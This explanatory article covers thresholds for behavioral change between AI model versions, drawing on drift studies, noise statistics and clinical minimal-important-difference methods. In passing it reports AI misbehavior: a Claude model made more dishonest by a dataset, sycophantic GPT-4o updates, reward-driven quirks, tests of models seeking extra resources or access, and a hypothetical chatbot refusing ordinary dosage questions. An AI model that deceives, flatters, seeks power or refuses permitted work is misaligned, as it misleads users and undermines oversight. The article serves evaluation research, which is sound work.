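# Setting meaningful thresholds for behavioral change between AI model versions

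## What it means for a model's behavior to change between versions

A large language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's replies, works from billions of numbers set during training. Developers adjust or replace those numbers every few weeks or months, and tests after an update often show a small change in behavior. The new model might flatter users slightly more, for example, or refuse slightly fewer requests. It is hard to say how large such a change must be to matter.

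Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early attempt to measure this kind of change. In 2023 they put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, reported that a first draft circulated that summer and a fuller version followed in the Harvard Data Science Review. In the study's most quoted result, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime fell in three months from 84% to 51%, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

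The first draft reported a larger drop, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither was really checking for divisors. On this account, the update had changed the model's default guess, which looked like a collapse of ability because the test had only one right answer.

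The journal version also included composites, and the reply explains those results less well. A model that always answered "prime" would have got every composite wrong, which is hard to reconcile with 84% accuracy. But the same March model could do well on one set of composites and very badly on the other. Chen, Zaharia and Zou included numbers such as 16,450, whose last digit shows that it isn't prime, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.

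Other parts of the study depend just as heavily on how one asks and how one marks:

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying primes, all numbers prime (first draft) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Identifying primes, composites included | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, with an instruction to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
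| Code accepted exactly as the model delivered it | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

A happy number is a whole number that eventually becomes 1 when it is repeatedly replaced by the sum of its squared digits. From the March version to the June version, accuracy at counting these numbers fell by 48 points when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, but rose by 5 points when it didn't. The June version had largely stopped following that instruction. On the coding problems, it had started wrapping its programs in formatting marks, which prevented the automatic checker from running them. After the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March one.

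It isn't obvious that GPT-4 got worse, and Zou himself told Scientific American that "better or worse" was very difficult to say in general. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do given the right prompt, from behavior, what it does in response to the prompt it actually gets. They find no evidence that GPT-4 lost capability, but concede that this is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. In October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked more broadly, in *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt.

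### What counts as a version

In the narrowest sense, a version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that a model ID such as claude-opus-4-8 refers to the same set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and that an updated model ships under a new ID. Other names can refer to different models over time. For example, OpenAI's *Models*, a catalogue for programmers, lists Chat Latest, which refers to whatever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses.

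Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behavior either. Anthropic warns that updates to the machinery around a model, such as its safety classifiers or the logic that picks each word, occasionally produce minor differences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a larger change when it compared replies from June and August under the same weights. One component of the model's bias had halved, while a related component stayed exactly the same. A single summary number might not have shown the change at all.

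Developers also change a model's behavior without retraining it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) to make the model more conversational. The same month, it mistakenly shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning under its "Extended" setting, and it corrected the error on February 4. For comparing behavior, a version is therefore best understood as the model together with its settings and system prompt on a given date.

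### Why updates shift behavior that nobody meant to change

Developers build a model in two broad stages. Pretraining, which is very expensive, teaches it to predict enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning then shapes how it replies, through example answers or through rewards for good ones. Because fine-tuning is much cheaper, developers repeat it often. All of the model's tasks draw on the same weights, so an adjustment for one purpose can disturb something unrelated. Zou compared the process to gene editing, where a change intended to have one effect can also have others.

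In one harmless example of this mechanism, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal happened to favor metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". As the word became more common in samples with the Nerdy instructions, its use also rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without them. Some of the model's replies containing the word then ended up in the training data for later models.

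Reading the training data beforehand may not reveal such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model was in use. They then built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with side effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict what a sample of 64 would do to a model. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading AI model was right in 86% on the same datasets, so some prediction is possible. These datasets are harder to predict than a typical training set because they came from a search for surprising effects. For now, developers mostly have to train the model and test it.

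### How a disposition becomes a score

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering users or refusing requests. Testers look for it by sampling the model's behavior, because nobody can infer it directly from the weights with much confidence. Asking the model to describe itself doesn't help, since the same altered weights produce the description.

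They write a set of prompts that give the disposition a chance to show itself. They collect several replies to each, since a model usually answers differently each time. A grader, which may be a person or another AI model working from written instructions, then marks every reply, and the testers take the average. With $n$ prompts and $k$ replies to each, the disposition score is

$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g(x_i, y_{ij}),$$

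where $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th reply to prompt $x_i$ and $g$ is the grader's mark. If the mark is 1 for replies that show the disposition and 0 for the rest, the score is simply the share of replies that show it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests, as one example, whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or access. Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six paraphrases each and collected two replies to each paraphrase, 360 in all. An AI grader sorted the replies by whether they sought the extra resource, declined it or hedged. Only declining counted as aligned, meaning well-behaved. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave the aligned answer 95.6% of the time.

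That 95.6% depends on several choices. Had Kaplan counted hedges as aligned, the score could only have gone up. Other testers give partial credit. The grader in Ye and colleagues' experiments marks each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it shows the behavior. The grader can also err, although Kaplan's assigned the same label 98.5% of the time when it marked the same 600 replies twice. The model's settings can matter more than these choices. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice only. Their scores differed by about 1 point when both reasoned before answering, and by 30 points with reasoning switched off.

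Averaging also loses information. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that a 1.6-point gain between two versions of Meta's Llama model was the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual questions.

### Detectable, noticeable, important

A change is detectable if it exceeds measurement noise, the amount a score moves when nobody has changed anything. Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked this for one of their results, that GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27% of opinion-poll questions between March and June. When they ran each version twice, the March version changed its answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%. The difference between versions was well above both figures, so the update clearly changed the model's behavior. This comparison doesn't show whether any ChatGPT users noticed the change or whether it made a difference to anyone.

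A change is noticeable if people perceive it, and important if it alters outcomes or would alter a decision. Whether people notice a change can be a poor guide to its importance, even if they tend to complain about what matters to them. Four hypothetical updates to a pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about medicines illustrate the difference.

- The chatbot starts refusing a third of ordinary dosage questions. Customers complain at once, and some of them guess at a dose. They notice the change, and it matters.
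- It starts opening every reply with "Great question!" Customers notice that too, roll their eyes, and take their tablets exactly as before.
- Among replies about a common painkiller, the share that omit a dangerous interaction goes from 1% to 2%. Nobody notices, because a customer who asks once has nothing to compare the reply with. Yet of every 100,000 people who ask, another 1,000 miss the warning.
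- It writes "but" where it used to write "however". Nobody notices, and nothing follows from it.

Detectability doesn't correspond to either of the others. A test of 200 replies about the painkiller would find about two omissions before the update and four after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the same 200 replies might be enough to establish the switch from "however" to "but" beyond doubt. People also sometimes notice changes that tests miss. OpenAI writes that the goblins never showed up as a drop in a test score. The company first investigated after complaints about ChatGPT's overfamiliar manner, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked that the investigation include them.

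With enough users, a change that most people don't notice can still be important. Heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so a fault that affects one more user in a thousand each week affects more than 900,000 people. Conversely, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observes that even subtle changes of tone can set off a backlash. Some backlashes do reveal a serious problem, as when users objected to the flattery of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and OpenAI withdrew it.

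### Regression tests and release criteria

A regression test is a fixed test that developers run on each new version of a model to find behavior that has become worse. The term comes from software engineering, where it usually means checking that a fix hasn't broken something else. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of this kind on Anthropic's models, which found, among other things, that one version returned JavaScript when the task called for Python. The paper argues that tests organized by type of risk can reveal declines that an overall correctness score doesn't show.

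A difference between versions is not yet a failure. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the probability that two successive versions handle the same request differently, for instance that one answers it and the other declines:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$. The developer can use a value above zero to identify which requests to inspect, since the new outcomes may well be better than the old ones. The measure also does not detect changes in an answer's content when both versions answer the request.

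To get from a test result to a decision, a developer needs a release criterion, which is a rule set in advance about which results allow a version to ship. Such a rule might block any update that raises the score for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or candor) by more than three points. The same kind of rule can apply after launch. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The announcement doesn't give the size of the increase or how large an increase OpenAI would have tolerated.

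Researchers in two older fields have spent decades working out how to set such a threshold. Medical researchers who score pain or fatigue by questionnaire look for the minimal important difference, the smallest difference in score that matters to patients. Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, look for the just noticeable difference, such as the smallest addition to a weight that a person holding it can reliably feel. Neither kind of threshold is much use if the test can't detect a change that small. When Kaplan compared two samples from the same unaltered model, the scores typically differed by about 3 points.

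## Thresholds drawn from the noise and spread of scores

Given Kaplan's 3 points of noise, one crude rule is to disregard any shift of 3 points or less. This is a distribution-based method, meaning that it sets a threshold from the spread or measurement error of the scores themselves. Such methods are easy to apply because they need no information about what a score means to anyone, and medical researchers use them often. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established*, a review of work on quality-of-life questionnaires, found 29 studies that had used them. Of these, 22 used half a standard deviation, 16 used the standard error of measurement and two used the minimal detectable change. A developer could compute any of these for a model.

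### Effect sizes and half a standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) is roughly the typical distance between one score and the average of all the scores. Dividing a change in the average by the SD gives the standardized effect size,

$$ES = \frac{\bar{x}_2-\bar{x}_1}{SD_1},$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are a group's mean scores before and after treatment, and $SD_1$ is the SD of the scores before it. If patients improve by 4 points on average on a fatigue questionnaire, and their scores had an SD of 8, the effect size is 0.5. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Researchers can turn this into a threshold, according to *Practical issues encountered while determining Minimal Clinically Important Difference in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, by taking 0.2, a third or a half of an SD as the smallest difference that matters.

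The formula gives no reason to choose one of those fractions over another. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* lists both 0.2 and 0.5 SD as equivalents of the important difference, although the second is two and a half times the first. A large effect size can also be unimportant in practice. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) imagine an obesity treatment in which patients lose an average of two pounds and an untreated group loses nothing. If weight loss hardly varies between patients, the effect size could be very large even though a two-pound loss is trivial.

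Half an SD has the best empirical support. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, reviewed 38 studies that had estimated a minimal important difference for a questionnaire. With a few exceptions, the estimates were close to half an SD, averaging 0.495 SD. Norman and colleagues attributed this pattern to a limit on human discrimination of about one part in seven. If patients are spread evenly over seven distinguishable levels of health, the SD is exactly two levels, so one level is half an SD.

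This calculation depends heavily on the number seven, though. *SOME LIMITS ON HUMAN PERCEPTION*, a summary of the perception experiments, gives the average capacity for judging a single quality, such as the size of a square, as 2.6 bits with an SD of 0.6 bits. That is about six levels, with a range of four to nine within one SD of the average. One level would be 0.9 SD of the scores if they were spread evenly over four levels, and 0.4 SD if they were spread evenly over nine.

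A more basic problem with the explanation is that if half an SD is the smallest difference people can tell apart, it marks what is noticeable, not what is important. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (De Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) makes essentially this objection. The explanation is also hard to transfer to AI models. Patients produce their own scores, so the limits of what they can tell apart may well affect the spread. A disposition score comes from a grader's marks on a model's replies, and there is no obvious reason for its SD to reflect what users can perceive.

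The half-SD rule is disputed. Farivar, Liu and Hays (2004), in *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, recomputed the estimates from the underlying studies. Their median was 0.42 SD, but the averages ranged from 0.11 to 2.31. Some of the studies had not isolated a minimal change. One had pooled patients with AIDS who got better with others who got much better. For questionnaires that put a single value on a person's overall health, the estimates were nearer 0.3. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich, in *The truly remarkable universality of half a standard deviation*, replied that the second look confirmed their rule. Even if they are right about the average, a range that wide makes half an SD a poor guess for any particular questionnaire, and a worse one for a test of a language model.

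### Measurement error and the reliable change index

Other distribution-based methods start from the error in a score. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from error. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same test twice to people whose condition is stable. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a single score, is then

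$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1-R},$$

where $R$ is the reliability. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Errors of ordinary bell-shaped form exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, which gives the minimal detectable change:

$$MDC = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times SEM.$$

The reliable change index (RCI) uses the same quantities to classify one person's change. In their worked example, Jacobson and Truax take a psychotherapy measure with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The SEM is 3.35 points and the standard error of a change is 4.74. A client whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of

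$$RCI = \frac{47.5-32.5}{4.74} = 3.16,$$

well beyond 1.96. Any rise of more than 9.3 points would have passed.

The other half of their criterion is where the client ends up. In the example, people in therapy average 40 on the measure and people who function well average 60, so the cut-off is halfway, at 50. The client has changed reliably but ends at 47.5, still closer to the therapy group's average. Using the index for AI models without a similar cut-off leaves out the part of the method for judging whether a change is important.

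These rules can give very different thresholds. At a reliability of 0.75, one SEM equals half an SD, which de Vet and colleagues take as a sign that both rules concern detecting change. But one patient's score on such a questionnaire would have to change by almost 1.4 SD to exceed the minimal detectable change. Reliability would have to reach about 0.97 for a change of half an SD to be detectable in one person. An average over many people has much less error, so a change that is undetectable in any one patient can be detectable in a group.

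The threshold depends on the choice of rule, even for a single questionnaire. In *A brief symptom index for advanced renal cell carcinoma*, a third of an SD was 2.1 to 2.4 points, the SEM was about 2.6, and half an SD was 3.1 to 3.6. From these estimates, the paper settles on a threshold range of 2 to 3 points, which excludes all the half-SD figures.

### Reliable change between model versions

Cacioli applied the RCI to language models by computing it for each test question, as clinicians do for each patient. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times in separate conversations, and a question's score was the share of correct answers. Cacioli compared Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3.

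To estimate reliability, Cacioli split the ten answers at random into two sets of five, checked how closely the sets agreed across questions, and repeated this 1,000 times. The reliability was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1, which gave SEMs of 0.058 and 0.062. The standard error of a change in one question's score, and the smallest detectable change, follow directly:

$$S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{0.058^2+0.062^2}\approx 0.085, \qquad 1.96\times 0.085\approx 0.167.$$

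A score based on ten answers moves in steps of 0.1, so a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten. The average over all 2,000 questions is far more precise. By the same arithmetic, its smallest detectable change is about 0.4 points, so the gains in average accuracy were well beyond the noise from repeated answers.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
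| Smallest detectable change in one question | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably declined | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions that reliably changed in either direction | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Questions always right or always wrong in both versions | 52.4% | 67.4% |

Reliable changes affected about a fifth of the questions for Llama and over a quarter for Qwen, with nearly as many losses as gains. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology on balance but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law. An unchanged disposition score could hide a similar split, for instance if a new version flattered people more about their essays and less about their business plans.

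Developers often test a model by collecting one answer per question at a setting that always picks the most probable next word. For the Llama pair, this method missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42%. A quarter of the 329 questions it flagged as changed had not changed reliably. Cacioli recommends sampling at least three answers per question and reporting the share of changed questions alongside the average.

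The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most questions were too easy or too hard for both versions of a pair to reveal any change. It's unclear how well the percentages would apply to larger models or to a test with better-matched difficulty. Scores rose on hard questions and fell on easy ones partly because of regression toward the middle, since a model's score on a question it always gets wrong can only improve.

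Using one SEM for all questions is a more serious weakness. A model's score out of ten has no noise on a question it always gets right, but a lot on a question it gets right half the time. On the second kind of question, scores would differ by two or more answers about half the time even if nothing had changed between versions. A true 5% threshold there would be five answers, not two. Cacioli reports finding even more reliable change with separate noise estimates for easy and hard questions, and so regards the single SEM as conservative, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Many of the smaller changes are probably noise, but the larger ones probably aren't. The median change among the flagged questions was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine for Qwen.

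For Llama, 21.3% of 2,000 is 426 questions, but the breakdown by direction lists 321 improvements and 270 declines, 591 in all. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce. Qwen's 254 declines fell below the 299 that shuffling could yield, so chance could account for that count. But randomly dividing Qwen's 560 changed questions into gains and losses would give about 280 of each, and rarely more than 299. The shuffle therefore seems to test whether gains outnumber losses, and it provides little evidence about whether the questions really changed.

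### Which standard deviation?

Every formula in this section contains an SD, and whoever uses the formula has to choose which variation that SD measures. Medical researchers face the same choice. *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims* distinguishes variation between patients from variation within a patient over time. Farivar and colleagues describe three versions of the effect size, which divide the same average change by the SD of patients' initial scores, the SD of their changes, or the SD of changes among patients whose condition stayed the same.

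The choice is even wider for a model. Suppose a flattery test has 350 prompts with two replies to each, and the current version flatters the user in 20% of its replies. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What varies | SD | Half an SD |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of flattery from one prompt to another | 30 points | 15 points |
| The rate of flattery that different users meet in a month | 10 points | 5 points |
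| The test score from one past version to another | 6 points | 3 points |
| The test score from one run to another on the same model | 1 point | 0.5 points |

If an update raises the score from 20% to 24%, the change is important under the half-SD rule when the SD comes from repeated runs or past versions, but not when it comes from users or prompts.

Only the variation between runs is noise in the sense used in the previous sections. Using its SD of 1 point as the SEM gives a minimal detectable change of 2.8 points, so the rise to 24% is detectable on these prompts. A developer who wants the result to hold for prompts outside the test must also allow for the choice of prompts.

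The SD across prompts depends heavily on how the testers wrote them. If they add a batch of prompts in which the user begs for praise, the SD will probably grow, and so will a threshold of half an SD, though nothing has changed for any actual user. Cacioli also used an SD across questions but, unlike the half-SD rule, multiplied it by $\sqrt{1-R}$, which removes most of the real variation between questions and leaves an estimate of the error.

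Using the SD across past versions perversely gives a looser threshold to a developer whose releases have been erratic. The SD across users is closest to what people experience, because it compares a shift with the differences that already exist between users. But if flattery harms people, a further 4 points could still do harm, even though some users already get a lot of it.

### How far scores drift between releases

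The SD across past versions can be large. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used 200 items from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusal, with three wordings of the instructions. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next, and they fell in 47.5% of the comparisons.

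Fan and colleagues simulated scores as if all three generations in a family had the same underlying success rate, to see how much of the shift between generations noise could explain. The simulated scores still moved by 2.2 points on average, and the real shifts were 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats results from different instructions and generations as independent, which they aren't, so Fan and colleagues offer the ratio as a description, not a significance test. The real shifts averaged 7.7 points even between models of the same size.

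Drift didn't always accumulate across generations. On the social bias benchmark, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0%. Someone who compared only the first and third generations would have seen a change of 2.3 points, about what noise alone produces, and missed a swing of more than 20 points in each direction.

The audit covers compressed models with at most 12 billion parameters and uses modified versions of four of its five benchmarks. Fan and colleagues conclude that a score applies only to the release tested and that developers should measure it again for the next. They explicitly decline to set a numerical threshold for drift. That seems right, since the average shift of 8 points shows how much these models have tended to move, which is no reason to consider a shift of that size acceptable on a bias test.

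### Alarms for silent changes

People who use a model through a company's servers often can't tell whether it has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a very cheap way to check. A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and at its lowest randomness setting it should always choose the most probable one. For some prompts, however, two tokens are practically tied for most probable, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model's weights can break the tie.

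One method sends short random prompts to the model three times each and keeps those whose answers begin with different tokens. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check compares three new answers per prompt with this record. On small open models that the researchers had altered, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. It would give an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one 87% of the time.

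They then monitored 53 commercially hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. At the monitored models' prices, hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per model.

Chauvin and colleagues want the alarm to go off for any change, however small, so it can go off both when a company has replaced the whole model and when an adjustment leaves every answer that matters to users unchanged. The distance between the old and new answers doesn't separate these cases well, because a slight change is enough to turn a tie into a fixed answer. The alarm is useful for deciding when to run a proper test of the dispositions one cares about, but it can't replace that test.

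Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict which questions the old version of a model would get right and the new one wrong. They studied six updates of open models, using benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one regression, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

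The signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far its probabilities or internal states had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple choice and easier mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No signal was best on every type of task, and combining several rarely improved on the best single one.

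Confidence was also much less useful under realistic conditions. On MMLU-Pro, it separated declines from other results fairly well among questions the old model had got right, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But somebody running a live service doesn't know which old answers were right, and across all questions confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repaired some declines but discarded improvements, and only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The size of a change in a model's output is therefore an unreliable guide even to whether an answer has become wrong, which is much easier to determine than whether the change affects anyone's life.

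### What a noise threshold can establish

The main objection to distribution-based methods is that they don't measure how important a change is. In the invented flattery test, the smallest detectable change was 2.8 points. If the developer collects four times as many replies to each prompt, random error halves and the smallest detectable change falls to 1.4 points. A rise of 2 points is now detectable, although its effect on users hasn't changed.

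Medical data support the objection. De Vet and colleagues cite one group of studies in which the change that patients considered important was about one SEM, and another, on disorders such as back and neck pain, in which it was 2.3 to 2.6 SEMs. The results differed partly because researchers required patients to report different amounts of improvement before counting it as important, and no property of the scores could have determined how much to require. De Vet and colleagues therefore prefer anchor-based methods, which use a judgment or outcome from outside the test.

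They still want researchers to calculate the minimal detectable change and compare it with the important change. If the important change is smaller, the test can't reliably detect it. The same check applies to a release rule. Suppose a developer has good evidence that a 2-point rise in flattery harms users, and blocks any update whose score rises by more than 2 points. With the original 350 prompts and two replies to each, noise alone would block about one harmless update in 13. An update that really raised flattery by 2 points would get through half the time.

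This test is too noisy to enforce the threshold based on the evidence about harm, even if that evidence is excellent. With four times as many replies, noise would block only about one harmless update in 400. The developer could then move the pass mark somewhat below 2 points and catch more harmful updates without blocking many harmless ones.

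## Thresholds drawn from patients' own judgments of change

An anchor-based method could test the flattery example's assumption that a 2-point rise harms users. Such a method relies on an outside judgment, called the anchor. In medicine, the anchor is usually the patient's rating of how much better or worse they feel than before treatment.

The method goes back to Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*. Many randomized trials had begun to use quality-of-life questionnaires as their main outcome, and it was hard to explain to clinicians what a given difference in points meant. Jaeschke and colleagues compared changes in score with patients' overall ratings of change in three studies of breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function in people with chronic heart and lung disease. The smallest important difference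 was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale. (This half point on the answer scale has no necessary connection with the half-SD rule.) They intended the figure for interpreting trial results and planning new trials. Guyatt, in *Interpreting treatment effects in randomised trials*, later put a moderate difference at about 1 point per question.

The half-point threshold was less consistent across analyses than its later popularity might suggest. Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues also analyzed trials in which a single patient alternated between a drug and a placebo or another drug. When patients rated the difference between two treatment periods as small, their scores differed by an average of 0.29 points per question.

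### Groups, individuals and responders

Researchers use "minimal important difference" and several similar terms for quantities that are easy to confuse. One is a difference between groups, such as when patients on a new drug finish a trial 3 points better, on average, than patients on a placebo. Another is a change within a person, such as when one patient's score rises from 40 to 46. A third is the responder cut-off, the gain at which researchers count someone as having benefited, which they need in order to report how many people the drug helped.

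Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal important change (MIC)*, use "minimal important change" only for change within a person. They assume that each patient has a personal threshold for an important change, and define the minimal important change as the average of those thresholds. Researchers often also use this average as the cut-off for counting a patient as a responder. The percentage of responders will then probably be about right, but the cut-off will misclassify some patients because their own thresholds are higher or lower than the average.

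Comparing a group difference with a threshold for individuals can be badly misleading. If a quarter of patients gain a full point per question, which is a moderate improvement, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.25 points, only half of Jaeschke and colleagues' threshold.

### Several thresholds from one data set

Suppose 100 patients complete a fatigue questionnaire before and after treatment, with higher scores meaning less fatigue. After treatment, they also say whether their fatigue is the same, a little better or much better. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody gets worse and all score gains are even numbers.

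| Gain in score | All patients | "The same" | "A little better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 20 | 14 |

The mean change method, the simplest and most common, takes the average gain of the patients who answered "a little better". Here, 20 patients gained a total of 110 points, an average of 5.5. Some researchers subtract the average gain of those who answered "the same", 2.1 points, which leaves 3.4. Terwee and colleagues regard this result as a difference between groups, which is not the same as the change one patient needs.

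Even with perfect data, the average change in the "a little better" group is higher than the point where "a little better" begins, because the group includes everyone from those who only just qualify to those who almost qualify as "much better". Terluin, Roos and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)*, showed this with 100,000 simulated patients. They set the average threshold for "a little better" at 7.5 points and the one for "much better" at 12.5. The mean change method returned 9.9, while the methods described next returned 7.5. With real patients, errors in the ratings pull the mean change estimate down, so it can be too high or too low.

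The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) method finds the cut-off that best separates the 34 patients who felt better from the 66 who didn't. Counting a gain of 6 or more as improvement misses 12 of the 34 (35%) and wrongly includes 10 of the 66 (15%). These error rates total 50.4%, the lowest for any cut-off in the table. No patient gained exactly 5, so researchers can set the threshold there, halfway between 4 and 6. But counting gains of 4 or more gives a total of 50.8%, which is almost as low. If one more of the patients who gained 4 points had said "a little better", the threshold would have dropped to 3.

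Predictive modeling uses the whole pattern of answers and is less jumpy. It fits a logistic regression, a curve for the probability that a patient with a given gain $x$ reports feeling better:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = C + Bx.$$

In the invented data, the odds of feeling better are 1 to 8 for patients with no gain, and double with every 2 points. This gives $C=-2.08$ and $B=0.347$. The threshold is the gain at which learning a patient's score leaves the probability that they feel better where it was before, at 34%:

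$$MIC_{\text{pred}}=\frac{\ln(34/66)-C}{B}=\frac{-0.66+2.08}{0.347}\approx 4.1.$$

A gain of that size is equally likely among patients who feel better and patients who don't, and any larger gain is evidence of improvement.

Unfortunately, this estimate depends on how many patients in the study improved. It is too high when more than half did and too low when fewer did, as *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke* explains. Terluin and colleagues give a correction for this:

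$$MIC_{\text{adj}}=MIC_{\text{pred}}-(0.090+0.103\,r)\times SD\times \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of patients who improved, $r$ is the correlation between patients' gains and their answers (better or not), and $SD$ is the standard deviation of the gains. With $q=0.34$, $r=0.56$ and $SD=3.9$, the threshold rises to 4.5.

*Estimating the minimal important change of single-item measures* (Terluin, Pua and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer version of the correction that also accounts for the reliability of the patients' ratings, $R$. It replaces the factor in brackets with $(0.8/R-0.5)\,r$. Terluin and colleagues simulated reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, which give thresholds of 5.0 and 6.3 in the invented data.

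| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Average gain of "a little better", minus that of "the same" | 3.4 |
| Predictive modeling | 4.1 |
| Predictive modeling, 2021 correction | 4.5 |
| ROC cut-off | 5 |
| Predictive modeling, 2026 correction, ratings of reliability 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Average gain of "a little better" | 5.5 |
| Predictive modeling, 2026 correction, ratings of reliability 0.4 | 6.3 |

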